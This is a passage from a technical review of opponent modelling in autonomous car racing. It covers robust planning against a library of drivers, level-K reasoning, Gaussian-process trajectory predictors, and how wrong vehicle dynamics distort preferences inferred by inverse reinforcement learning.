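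Suppose the library contains one driver who yields and one who defends. Overtaking has a cost of 1 against the yielding driver and 6 against the defending one, while staying behind has a cost of 3 against either. If the observing car assigns an 80% probability to its opponent yielding, overtaking has an expected cost of 2, less than the cost of staying behind. With ρ at 1, the worst permitted belief lowers that probability to 40%, which raises the expected cost to 4, so the car stays behind. If the car's estimate rises to 98%, the worst permitted belief is 84%, so the expected cost of overtaking is 1.8 and the car overtakes.

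In both cases the robust cost equals the average cost plus √ρ times the standard deviation. The car therefore drives more boldly as its uncertainty falls, even though its cost weights and ρ stay the same. A rival could mistake this growing certainty for a change in preferences, just as an observer can mistake a driver's low estimate of a danger for risk tolerance.

The calculation on the car uses the eight draws instead of the full library and gives each draw a starting probability of one eighth. Sinha and colleagues report robustness as ρ divided by the number of draws, with settings from 0.001 to 1. At a setting of 1, the constraint allows q to put all its probability on a single draw, so the car plans for the worst of the eight. This is very cautious while the belief is spread over ten drivers. When one driver has a probability of 95%, all eight draws are that driver about two thirds of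 the time, and planning for the worst case then means planning for that driver.

### What adaptation added in simulated races

The simulator gives both cars the same dynamics, a bicycle model with tyre slip. The team measured the model's values, such as mass, grip and maximum acceleration, on the real vehicle. The opponents in the main test all came from the strictest training group and started on the inside in half the races and on the outside in the rest. Two equally good drivers should therefore each win about half the time. Sinha and colleagues point out that a win rate significantly above 0.5 is meaningful because the cars are physically identical. If one car had better tyres, it could win 59% of races without a better strategy.

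The team ran 400 two-lap races for each entry in the table, 40 against each of the ten opponents. The opponents never adapted.

| Robustness | Win rate without adaptation | Win rate with adaptation | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 0.84 |
| 0.025 | 0.593 | 0.600 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.538 | 0.588 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.573 | 0.0098 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.593 | 0.0013 |
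| 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.590 | 0.00024 |

At the highest robustness setting, adaptation raised the win rate from 0.498 to 0.590 (standard error 0.025 for each). At the two lowest settings, it made no significant difference. The least robust car had a win rate of 0.593 without learning about its opponents, presumably because its cost weights suited the track. Adaptation therefore recovered the wins lost to caution but did not raise the win rate above that of the least robust car.

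Caution would still be worthwhile if it made racing safer. To measure safety, Sinha and colleagues calculated how long the cars would take to collide if both kept their current velocities. In races without adaptation, this time was below half a second in 7.86% of readings at the lowest robustness setting, 4.75% at 0.2 and 5.76% at the highest. They expect adaptation to make the car more aggressive as it learns, but they don't report these figures for adaptive cars. There is therefore good support for the claim that adaptation restores the win rate, but much less for the claim that it does so without reducing safety.

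The simulated car took about 150 steps, or 15 seconds, to identify its opponent, judging by when its cumulative regret levelled off. By then, nearly two thirds of a 23-second race was over. Adaptation might help more in a longer race, provided the opponent kept driving the same way. The car's belief about its opponent can also be useful before it settles, since ruling out the most dangerous drivers may be enough to let the car pass.

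### Opponents from outside the library

A real rival is unlikely to match any of the ten drivers exactly. Sinha and colleagues therefore raced the car in simulation against two opponents with quite different software. The first predicts the other car's path, then searches for a route around it by growing a tree of randomly sampled points. The second switches between fixed lanes using a policy learned by trial and error, with a safety rule that overrides decisions likely to cause a collision. The table gives win rates over 180 races for each entry.

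| Opponent | Robustness | Without adaptation | With adaptation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.001 | 0.633 | 0.683 | 0.28 |
| Tree search | 1.0 | 0.483 | 0.717 | 0.000006 |
| Lane switching | 0.001 | 0.494 | 0.589 | 0.059 |
| Lane switching | 1.0 | 0.572 | 0.739 | 0.001 |

Adaptation helped even more against these two than against the library's own drivers, although the car could not have identified either opponent correctly. A car with adaptation and high robustness also outperformed one with no adaptation and almost no robustness. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a car which stays uncertain is better prepared for surprising moves, but they did not test this explanation. Two opponents are too few to show that the method works against unfamiliar software in general.

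A win rate also can't establish that the observing car has recovered its opponent's preferences. Identical cars rule out better hardware as the reason for winning, but a library driver with the wrong weights can still help predict where the opponent will go next.

### What stays unequal on real cars

Sinha and colleagues also tested identification on real cars, with one pair of drivers from the library. The observing car needed roughly four times as many observations as in simulation, which would take about a minute at the simulator's rate. They attribute the delay to sensing. Each car estimated its position by comparing laser range readings with a map, whereas the simulator supplied exact positions. Glass and metal surfaces also distorted the laser readings in ways the simulator did not reproduce.

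Position errors matter because the method calculates how probable each move would be from a particular place on the track. If the observing car overestimates its opponent's distance from a bend, ordinary braking looks early, and a more cautious driver in the library becomes a better match. Sensing was easier in the test than it would be in a competition, because each car sent its estimated position to the other over a wireless network. The belief settled on the right driver, which is encouraging, but one pairing is not enough to establish how often that would happen.

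The cars can also differ. IEEE Vehicular Technology Society's *30th Roboracer Autonomous Racing Competition at VTC2026-Fall* describes the vehicles and hardware as standardised. However, Roboracer's (2025) rules for an earlier competition allow any tyres that fit, any battery capacity, any onboard computer, and either two- or four-wheel drive. They cap the motor's power, but teams may fit a weaker motor. A car can measure a rival's length with its laser scanner, but not the rival's tyre grip or battery charge. Organisers can remove such differences entirely only in a simulated competition, such as AutoDRIVE Ecosystem's *RoboRacer Sim Racing League @ ICRA 2026*.

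FormulaZero has no way to represent differences between cars. Every driver in its library learned to race the same simulated car, so the method can only attribute an unusual trajectory to the driver. Suppose an opponent's worn tyres have 20% less grip, which lowers its maximum speed in a bend by about 11%. The closest match in the library may be a driver with a heavy penalty on sideways acceleration. Forecasts based on that driver could be accurate for many laps. But they could fail when the observing car tries to overtake, because a driver with that penalty might corner harder to stay ahead, which the worn tyres would not allow.

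Full-size cars with identical hardware can also become unequal during a race, for example if their tyres warm up at different rates. At Imola, the leading car slowed dramatically because of a technical fault, and the car following less than a second behind ran into it. A model based on the specification of a healthy car would not have predicted how the faulty one moved.

### Estimating how many steps ahead an opponent reasons

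Two opponents with the same car and preferences can behave differently if one thinks further ahead about its rival's decisions. *Competition-Aware Decision-Making Approach for Mobile Robots in Racing Scenarios* (Ji, Bae et al., 2024) treats this depth of reasoning as the hidden variable. In its simulations, a leading robot tries to stop a following robot from overtaking.

FormulaZero uses level-K reasoning, in which a level-0 player treats the other robot as a stationary obstacle. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. Level-K reasoning avoids the endless regress of common knowledge, because each player's chain of reasoning stops at level 0. These levels of player reasoning are unrelated to the level-1 and level-2 inference of Khan and colleagues, which concerns what an observer estimates.

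The robots have two wheels and follow the unicycle model, with no limit on grip. Each one chooses between nine trajectories, which combine three accelerations with three positions across the track. The follower's reward combines progress, distance gained on the leader and sideways clearance, with the same weights for every follower. The leader's reward is the negative of the follower's. The one known difference between the vehicles is top speed, which is 0.61 m/s for the follower and 0.60 m/s for the leader, to encourage overtaking.

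Once a second, the leader compares the follower's latest movement with the paths that followers at levels 0, 1 and 2 would have taken. It adds 0.5 to the probability of the closest level and rescales all three to sum to 1. If the levels start out equally likely, one observation raises the probability of the best match from 33% to 56%, and a second match raises it to 70%. The leader then acts one level higher than its estimate. Even after a long run at one level, two consecutive observations that match another level change the estimate. The method can therefore adapt to an opponent who switches tactics, whereas the FormulaZero tests used opponents whose software stayed the same.

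Ji and colleagues found that when the opponent switched levels, the leader still detected the change too late to block. Their new controller mixes in up to 20% of the response to the least likely level. At 20%, if the best response is to aim for a point 1 m across the track and the response to the least likely level is to aim for 2 m, the leader aims for 1.2 m. Like FormulaZero's robust cost, this prepares the car for an opponent that differs from its estimate. But the mixture does not account for how bad each mistake would be, and the share given to the unlikely response grows the longer the estimated level stays the same.

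The team compared the new controller with a standard level-K controller that always relies on its estimate. Both blocked every attempt by simulated followers that stayed at one level. Against followers that chose trajectories at random, the standard controller blocked 94% of attempts and the new one 96.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The new controller's advantage was much larger against human drivers. Ten people drove the simulated follower with a steering wheel and pedals, making 20 attempts each. The standard controller blocked 79.5% of their attempts and the new one 91%.

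The scoring behind these rates favoured both controllers. A run counted as a block unless the follower passed within 60 seconds without a collision, so a crash counted as a success. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the controller causes collisions when the opponent is extremely aggressive. The follower could also start up to 2 m behind, but with both robots at top speed it would gain only 0.6 m in 60 seconds, so some runs may have counted as blocks because time ran out.

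The human tests do not show that the estimated levels describe how people think, since nobody measured the drivers' reasoning independently. The method gives every follower the same reward weights, so it can only explain differences between people as differences in level. If a person hangs back because they dislike near misses, the method will assign them whichever level predicts the most similar path.

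## Racing predictors that do not separate the car from the driver

To overtake safely, a car needs to predict accurately where its opponent will be over the next second or so. It can do this without knowing whether the opponent is slow because of worn tyres or cautious software, so some racing methods learn the opponent's motion as a whole. Zhu, Busch and colleagues (2022), in *A Gaussian Process Model for Opponent Prediction in Autonomous Racing*, argue that competitors closely guard their cars' capabilities and their strategies, but that an observer may well have data from past races.

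If x is the opponent's state and y is the observing car's, a method that uses the split writes the opponent's next state as f(x, π(x, y)), with one function for the vehicle and another for the driver. Zhu and colleagues replace both with a single unknown function:

x(t+1) = g(x(t), y(t))

They assume that the vehicle and driver both respond smoothly and that the opponent's way of driving does not change. They do not estimate preferences θ, so they cannot mistake a property of the car for a preference.

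### Learning from similar moments

Zhu and colleagues learn g with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar past cases and reports how uncertain each prediction is. A formula called the kernel measures the similarity of two situations. In its standard form, the kernel they use is

k = (1 + √3 d/l) exp(−√3 d/l)

where d is the distance between the two situations and l sets how quickly similarity fades. Identical situations have a k of 1.

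Suppose the model has only one recorded example, in which the opponent then moved 5 cm to the left. If a new situation is a distance of l/2 from that example, k is 0.78. Ignoring measurement noise, the model predicts a move of 3.9 cm to the left, with a standard deviation 62% of its value before any data. At a distance of 2l, k is 0.14. The predicted move shrinks to 0.7 cm and the standard deviation is 99% of its original value, because the example is hardly relevant. With thousands of examples, the prediction combines all of them, and the closest usually matter most.

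The model predicts the change in the opponent's state over the next 0.1 seconds. Its inputs are the gaps between the cars along and across the track; the opponent's sideways position, heading, speed and turning rate; the observing car's heading and speed; and the curvature of the track at several points ahead. Positions and headings are measured relative to the track, so examples from one circuit can help on another.

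The training examples came from simulated races on randomly generated tracks, in which the observing car started behind an opponent that tried to block it. The opponent's cost function included the term

q × (sideways distance between the cars)² / (1 + (distance along the track)²)

A larger q makes the opponent block more aggressively, and the training races used a q of 200. The model learned from 5,000 examples, or just over eight minutes of driving.

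The opponent model does not include mass, tyre grip or engine power. Physics affects it only through the choice of inputs and the training examples, which a simulator generated with a dynamic bicycle model. The model can therefore make physically impossible forecasts. For instance, it treats the parts of the state as independent, so a sampled forecast could move the car slightly further than its predicted speed allows. The observing car, by contrast, plans its own motion with a dynamic bicycle model.

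### From one step to an overtaking plan

The planner needs a forecast longer than 0.1 seconds, so the software applies the model repeatedly:

1. It starts ten copies of the opponent from the measured state.
2. For each copy, it draws a random change from the distribution that the Gaussian process predicts, and adds it to the state.
3. It moves the observing car to the next point in its own plan and repeats the draw, until the forecast covers one second.
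4. At each time step, it calculates the average and the spread of the ten copies.

The planner then surrounds each forecast position with an ellipse. It takes an inner ellipse that just covers the car and lengthens each half-axis by γ standard deviations of the forecast. If the inner half-axis is 0.25 m, the standard deviation is 0.05 m and γ is 2, the outer half-axis is 0.35 m. The planner may enter the added 0.1 m for a penalty when this would gain a lot of progress, but it may not enter the inner ellipse. LUCIDGames builds its safety zones similarly, but their size reflects uncertainty about preferences.

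### Results in simulation and on small cars

Zhu and colleagues compared their model with two alternatives in simulated races from 100 starting positions. One assumed that the opponent would keep its speed and turning rate. The other modelled the car and driver separately, using the opponent's true vehicle model and its true cost function without the blocking term. The table gives the average error and standard deviation when the cars were within two car lengths of each other.

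| Predictor | Sideways error (m) | Error along the track (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.020 ± 0.077 | 0.026 ± 0.077 |
| Constant speed and turning rate | 0.064 ± 0.15 | −0.037 ± 0.097 |
| Cost function without blocking | −0.057 ± 0.21 | 0.11 ± 0.16 |

A perfect model of the car did not make up for the missing preference. But the comparison is not a fair test of separating the car from the driver in general, because the Gaussian process was trained on thousands of examples of blocking, while the cost-based predictor could not represent it. An inverse method that estimated q from the opponent's motion might have done much better.

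Without retraining the model, the team then varied q, which changed the opponent's preferences but not its vehicle. The car using the Gaussian process crashed in fewer than 10% of races at every setting, about as rarely as a car given its opponent's actual plan. Its win rate was clearly the highest only at the q used in training.

The team ran ten races with each of two predictors on physical one-tenth-scale cars. They capped the observing car's speed at 2.8 m/s and the opponent's at 2.0 m/s. With the Gaussian process, the observing car overtook four times, stayed safely behind five times and touched wheels once. With the cost-based predictor, it overtook three times, touched wheels twice and had five major collisions. The overtaking rates are too close to rank the two methods. The difference in major collisions is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.03 by Fisher's exact test), but the opponent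 used the kind of blocking that the Gaussian process had learned.

### Using the opponent's recent history

The Gaussian process uses only the current moment, when a blocker may have the same position and speed as a driver following the racing line. In *Kernel-based Metrics Learning for Uncertain Opponent Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Racing*, Lee, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They ran 20 races per predictor on tenth-scale cars, half against a blocking opponent and half against one that ignored the observing car.

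| Predictor | Overtakes per race | Major collisions per race |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, current moment only | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Constant speed and turning rate | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gaussian process with history | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Gaussian process with history and similarity training | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Opponent's own current plan | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The version limited to the current moment did worse than assuming constant motion. Lee and colleagues attribute its collisions to confusion between blocking and non-blocking behaviour. Their own method uses a neural network to condense the last ten time steps of both cars' motion into eleven numbers, from which a Gaussian process predicts the next step. The similarity training pushes the network to give two histories similar numbers when similar movements follow them, and it needs no labels for which opponent was blocking.

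The best version outperformed even a planner that was given the opponent's own plan, which is possible because opponents revise their plans during the race. Lee and colleagues call the eleven numbers a driving policy, which is reasonable when all the opponents drive the same car. If the cars differed, a heavy car that turns slowly and a driver who prefers to turn slowly could get the same numbers, because the training depends only on how the car moves.

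The team also tested the model on an opponent that moved out of the way, a behaviour that was not in its training data. The similarity training gave more realistic uncertainty estimates than ordinary training. This comparison covered only the forecasts, so it does not show whether the car would overtake unfamiliar opponents more safely.

### Learning what helps to win the race

Toyota Research Institute's *Learn Thy Enemy* (2023) goes further and evaluates its description of the opponent by whether it helps the observing car win. An accurate description of the opponent's habits on an empty straight has little value if it never affects who gets ahead. The method combines reinforcement learning, which improves a driving policy by trial and error, with self-supervised learning about the opponent, which needs no human labels. Each driver in FormulaZero's library has explicit cost weights, whereas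 this method learns which characteristics of an opponent matter for the race.

The researchers tested the method on a model of a major real racetrack in the driving simulator CARLA. The method substantially outperformed several alternatives, which suggests that a car can learn useful information about an opponent while racing against it. The results do not show whether that information was about the opponent's car or its driver, because either can help the observing car win.

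### Several opponents and full-size cars

Methods for racing several cars often use simpler opponent models. *M-Predictive Spliner* (Imholz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) fits two Gaussian processes to each opponent, which give its sideways position and speed at each point on the track. The observing car follows an opponent for a lap to collect the data. The forecasts do not account for the observing car's own movements, so they cannot predict that an opponent will block an overtaking attempt.

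On a real tenth-scale car, the method's overtaking success rate averaged 91.65% across four types of single opponent. It succeeded 20 times and failed twice, while its single-opponent predecessor failed five times. The team also demonstrated it against two opponents and found that overtaking took nearly the same total time as with one.

With several cars ahead, the planner calculates the region where it will catch the closest one, and treats the others only as obstacles if they are in the way. Imholz and colleagues found that calculating more of these regions took time and brought little benefit, because the regions rarely overlapped. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Autonomous Racing*, object that focusing on the closest car hides gaps between cars. Their planner forecasts a corridor for every opponent, widens it where the forecast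 is uncertain, and accepts a gap only if it stays wide enough throughout. In simulated dense traffic, their car completed more than 81% of its overtaking attempts. How closely the opponents are bunched may explain the disagreement.

Overtaking rates also depend heavily on the planner. In *DBF-MA*, Weiss, Kulkarni and Behl (2025) gave three planners the opponent's true future trajectory in 1,800 simulated scenarios, with racing-line speeds of up to 150 mph. The opponent kept to the racing line and did not block. The paper's planner overtook in 87% of scenarios, while the single-opponent predecessor of M-Predictive Spliner overtook in fewer than 3% and collided in 558. The predecessor's planned manoeuvres exceeded the car's physical limits. A planner can therefore fail even when given its opponent's true trajectory, if it models its own car poorly.

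Hoffmann and colleagues, the winning team in the first A2RL competition, used a simple forecast for full-size cars. They computed a fast racing line and scaled its speed to match each opponent's. If an opponent was travelling at 95% of the racing line's speed, the software assumed that it would stay at 95% throughout the forecast. This single factor combines the effects of the opponent's car and its driving software. It cannot predict early braking, because a car can match the racing line's speed along a whole straight and still brake sooner than expected. In a duel before the final, an opponent braked earlier than the software predicted, and the cars crashed.

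In *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*, Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026) instead use full-scale racing data to learn how opponents respond. They keep this model separate from a detailed model of their own car's dynamics and acceleration limits. The position error of each forecast, averaged over three seconds, had a mean of 1.58 m but a median of 0.68 m across forecasts, so most forecasts were good and a minority were much worse. The mean matters for safety because a collision is more likely to come from a bad forecast than from a typical one. The complete system succeeded in 88.3% of simulated interactions.

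### What the split buys

The closest controlled comparison comes from road driving. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, simulated an automated car that had to merge in front of a human driver to avoid two trucks. To do well, the car had to anticipate that the human would slow down to make room. One version of the car inferred the human's cost function, and another used a neural network trained to predict the human's controls directly.

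When the assumptions about the human were correct, inferring the cost function required the least data. This method could learn from recordings of the human responding to other cars. The neural network did not improve with the same recordings, or even with new data from its own driving. It improved only after the researchers added examples from close to the best possible manoeuvre. The cost-based method also transferred better to new situations. It remained useful when its assumptions about the human were wrong, but partly because its mistakes happened to suit a planner with a short horizon.

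The neural network in Swamy and colleagues' study predicted accelerations and turning rates, which the usual equations of motion converted into positions. Both versions they compared therefore had a separate vehicle model, and the comparison tested the value of assuming a cost function. Zhu and colleagues assume neither a cost function nor a separate vehicle model, and no experiment described here isolates the effect of dropping the vehicle model.

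The difference should be greatest when the opponent's car changes. Suppose an opponent always uses 90% of the available sideways grip. On a bend of 50 m radius with a friction coefficient μ of 0.9, it travels at 19.9 m/s. If rain reduces μ to 0.7, a model that separates the car from the driver can keep the same preference and, given the new grip, predict 17.6 m/s. A model of the whole behaviour can take the lower speed as input, but it needs new examples from wet races because, in its dry-weather examples, a car at that speed was about to accelerate.

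A change of track is easier for the model of Zhu and colleagues to handle, because its inputs include the curvature ahead and it can reuse what it learned about similar bends. The Gaussian processes in M-Predictive Spliner record what an opponent does at each point on one circuit, so they have to be retrained for another.

New opponents are difficult for both approaches. A cost function can represent an unfamiliar driver if it contains the right terms, but the predictor without a blocking term failed against a blocker. How well learned methods handle a new opponent depends on whether their training covered similar behaviour. *End2Race* (2025) reports safety rates above 90% for its learned policies on new tracks, against an opponent running software not used in their training. A map-based expert was slightly safer, at 93.9%, so the test does not show that learning was necessary for safety.

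*Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) varies its opponents using two numbers, one for speed and one for how sharply they steer. These are easy to interpret as descriptions of motion, but a low speed number could reflect a weak engine or a cautious driver. Fitted cost weights can be just as ambiguous, as the Roborace style weights showed, even though their names suggest they describe the driver.

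An engineer investigating a crash can use a cost function to check whether the software gave too little weight to blocking, then simulate the encounter again with a higher weight. If the predictor is a Gaussian process, the engineer can look for recorded moments similar to the one before the crash, and may find none. The eleven numbers that Lee and colleagues use have no assigned meanings, so the engineer would first have to work out what each one represents.

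## How wrong dynamics distort the inferred preferences

A cost function helps an engineer explain a crash only if its weights describe the driver's preferences. An observer infers those weights by finding preferences that would make the driving sensible if the vehicle responded as the observer assumes. If the driver expected the vehicle to respond differently, the observer will mistake that difference for a preference. For drivers who follow the softmax rule, a short calculation gives the size of the error.

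### From choices back to rewards

Theorists usually do this calculation with rewards instead of costs, and write s for the state and a for the action. The long-run value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + g E[V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the value of being there. The discount factor g, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the future. E is the average over the next states that the driver expects, so it depends on the driver's internal dynamics model. A softmax driver chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q):

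π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / exp(V(s)),  where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,b))

and the sum runs over all the available actions b. Taking logarithms gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the formula for Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − g E[V(s′)]

The observer can estimate π by watching the driver for long enough, but has to calculate the last term from assumed dynamics. If V stays fixed, wrong dynamics change the inferred reward by

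inferred r − true r = g × (E[V(s′)] under the driver's dynamics − E[V(s′)] under the observer's)

### A driver who doubts the van

Suppose the driver of a loaded van is considering a gap in traffic. Getting through is worth 10, failing is worth 0, and g is 0.9. The driver knows the van is slow and so expects a 0.6 chance of success, which makes the prospect worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The observer assumes an ordinary car with a 0.9 chance, which makes the prospect worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The observer therefore understates the driver's liking for the manoeuvre by 2.7.

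If waiting is also worth 5.4 and the driver neither likes nor dislikes the manoeuvre, the driver will go half the time. The observer, who thinks that going offers 8.1, can explain this hesitation only by inferring that the driver dislikes the manoeuvre by 2.7. This predicts the driver's behaviour at similar gaps perfectly. But once the van is empty and the driver also counts on a 0.9 chance, the driver will go 94% of the time, while the observer still predicts 50%.

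The error has the opposite sign if the driver's car is quicker than the observer assumes. If the driver expects a 0.9 chance of success and the observer assumes 0.6, the observer will overestimate how much the driver likes the manoeuvre by 2.7, and may judge the driver to be aggressive. The error is also proportional to the difference in value between success and failure, so the same mistake about the vehicle distorts the inferred preferences most when that difference is largest.

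In practice V changes, because the observer calculates it from the inferred rewards and the same wrong dynamics. An error about one state can therefore spread to the states that lead to it.

A good fit does not rule out these distortions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that the formula for r works for any assumed dynamics, any choice of V and any driver who gives every action a nonzero probability. An observer who allows every possible reward function can therefore explain the driver's choices exactly, however wrong the assumed dynamics are.

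### Potential shaping

Because V can be chosen freely, many reward functions also remain equally possible even when the dynamics are correct. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting unknowns. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 unknown rewards, but the driver's behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers because the four action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves 100 free values, one for each state.

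These free numbers correspond to potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward without changing the driver's choices:

new r(s,a) = r(s,a) + g E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state. Suppose Φ is 10 when a car is alongside a gap and 0 everywhere else. The driver then receives an extra 9 for pulling alongside and loses 10 on leaving that position one step later, whatever they do next. With a discount factor of 0.9, these changes add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 from the start, so an observer cannot tell whether the driver enjoys pulling alongside gaps and dislikes what follows, or is indifferent to both.

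The ambiguity matters only when the dynamics change. If the driver moves to a slower car that gets alongside only half the time, the attempt still earns 9, but the loss of 10 follows only half the time. The attempt is now worth 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 more than under the original reward, so the two reward functions no longer predict the same behaviour, as they did in the old car.

### Watching the same preferences under different dynamics

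This difference in behaviour can help an observer choose between reward functions. Let r be the driver's liking for going through the gap, and D the extra value of having got through. If waiting is worth 5.4, the log-odds of going are

r + 0.9 × (chance of success) × D − 5.4

If a driver with a 0.6 chance goes half the time, the log-odds of going are 0, so r + 0.54D = 5.4. Both r = 0 with D = 10 and r = 2.7 with D = 5 satisfy this equation. If another driver with the same preferences has a 0.9 chance and goes 94% of the time, the log-odds are 2.7, so r + 0.81D = 8.1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.27D = 2.7, so D = 10 and r = 0.

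Cao and colleagues prove a general version, in which each driver can have a different value function. Observing two drivers with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics, or different discount factors, identifies the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't matter because it changes the value of every option by the same amount. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the dynamics are not different enough when one potential under the first dynamics and another under the second can change the reward in exactly the same way.

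Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. They write one equation for each state and action. The unknowns are the two drivers' values for each state, so n states give 2n unknowns. The reward is identifiable exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, which leaves only one combination of the unknowns undetermined. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 100 squares, and its moves were partly random. Observing it at two levels of randomness, 0.4 and 0.2, was enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

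The test needs accurate dynamics because small errors can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore derive a safety margin. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the matrix's distance from losing rank must exceed about 2.5 times the error in the dynamics.

Some preferences cannot be inferred no matter how many drivers are observed. A driver may hate rain, but no steering or braking changes the weather, so no choice reveals the dislike. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable when part of the state evolves independently of everything else. In their grid with random wind, observing four agents under different wind patterns did not identify the reward, but it was still enough to predict the best behaviour under new patterns.

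The drivers must also share the same preferences, which is a harder condition to meet on the road because the purpose of the inference is usually to find out how their preferences differ. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one agent whose environment changes. For example, an observer could watch one driver in the same van when it is loaded and empty, or on dry and wet roads. The observer would still need to know how the van responds in each condition and be confident that the driver knows too. A car that observes an unfamiliar driver for ten seconds will rarely have such a comparison.

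### No guarantee for nearly correct dynamics

Nearly correct dynamics do not guarantee nearly correct preferences. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that when the dynamics are wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to rank the driver's options exactly as the true reward does. They presumed that a small mismatch would still give a similar ranking, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that this is not guaranteed either.

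Their definition of robustness compares the observer's model of behaviour with the process that really produces it. The observer may infer any reward function that, under the model, gives the same behaviour as the driver's true reward does in reality. For the model to be ε-robust, every such reward must be within a distance ε of the true one. The model must also be accurate to within ε when its assumptions are correct, and be able to reproduce any behaviour that could occur.

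The distance has to ignore differences that don't affect how a driver ranks possible ways of driving, known as policies. Skalse and Abate calculate it in three steps:

1. For each reward function, they find the smallest equivalent one, after allowing for potential shaping and for changes that leave each action's expected reward the same.
2. They divide it by its length, so that doubling every reward makes no difference.
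3. They take half the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5, one reward gives almost no information about the other, and most pairs of reward functions are about this far apart.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's transition function differs at all from the driver's, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds for both softmax drivers and drivers who always choose the best action. But an observer can be wrong about how consistently a softmax driver picks the better action and still recover the correct ranking.

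The gap example shows why such a small mismatch matters. Suppose the driver's reward rises by 2 for getting through and falls by 3 for failing. For a driver who counts on a 0.6 chance of getting through, the expected change in reward is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. An observer who assumes a 0.61 chance calculates a change of 0.05. If both adjustments are multiplied by 1,000, the driver's expected change is still 0, but the observer's is 50. The driver behaves the same way with or without the adjustments, so the observer infers the same reward in both cases and must be badly wrong in at least one.

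One example uses a grid on which an agent sometimes slips diagonally. Two reward functions look identical on this grid, where both favour going right. When the agent stops slipping, one still favours going right, but the other favours going left.

This is a worst-case result. A single pair of rewards like these breaks the guarantee, even if nobody would expect a real driver to have them. The theorem shows that an observer needs some further assumption about the reward to rule out a large error in the inferred preferences, but not that a 1% error in the dynamics usually causes one.

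### Learning to drive from someone else's car

In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied a practical consequence of the same problem. Their example is an automated car that learns from expert demonstrations in another car with different technical characteristics. They measured how well the learner performs under the true reward, not how accurately it infers that reward.

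A standard method makes the learner spend the same share of its time in each state as the expert did. This can reduce the learner's reward when its vehicle's dynamics differ from the expert's. Suppose an expert tries to reach a good state, worth 1 at every later step, but has a 0.1 probability of slipping into a bad state, worth −1 at every later step. The learner's vehicle never slips, so the learner deliberately enters the bad state 10% of the time to match the expert's record. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected total reward is 7.2, whereas always entering the good state would give 9.

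Viano and colleagues prove that the loss caused by the mismatch is at most

g × (largest reward) × (distance between the dynamics) / (1 − g)²

The distance is the largest total difference between the two sets of next-state probabilities for any state and action. If the chances of success are 0.6 and 0.9, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and g is 0.9, the bound is 54. Total rewards can differ by at most 20, so the bound is uninformative here. With two possible outcomes, it is useful only when the chances differ by less than about 0.11.

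Their remedy is to train the learner against an imaginary opponent. With a small probability at each step, the opponent takes control and makes the worst possible move. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It calculates how often the learner and opponent together visit each state.
2. It raises the reward of states that the expert visited more often than they do, and lowers the reward of states that the expert visited less often.
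3. It finds the learner's best policy against the opponent under the new rewards.

In the example, an opponent that takes control 10% of the time accounts for the expert's slips. The learner can then aim for the good state every time, and the loss disappears when it drives without the opponent.

Viano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, with up to 20% randomness in the expert's moves and up to 10% in the learner's. The standard method got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust method's performance stayed close to that of a learner that knew the true reward. When the expert's moves had little randomness, the robust method was sometimes too cautious and did slightly worse than the standard one. The main comparison used the best-performing opponent strength, which an engineer would not know in advance. If the opponent is too weak, the robust method's performance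 falls with the mismatch much as the standard method's does. Choosing the strength well requires a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics.

Allowing for a mismatch in the dynamics is more useful for a car learning to drive than for one inferring whether another driver is bold, because it does not separate the driver's own hesitation from hesitation caused by the vehicle.

### How far a short list of preferences helps

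Driving methods rarely allow every possible reward function. LUCIDGames estimates three numbers per driver, and the Roborace software estimates two. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards could avoid their negative result, provided the true reward is still among those allowed.

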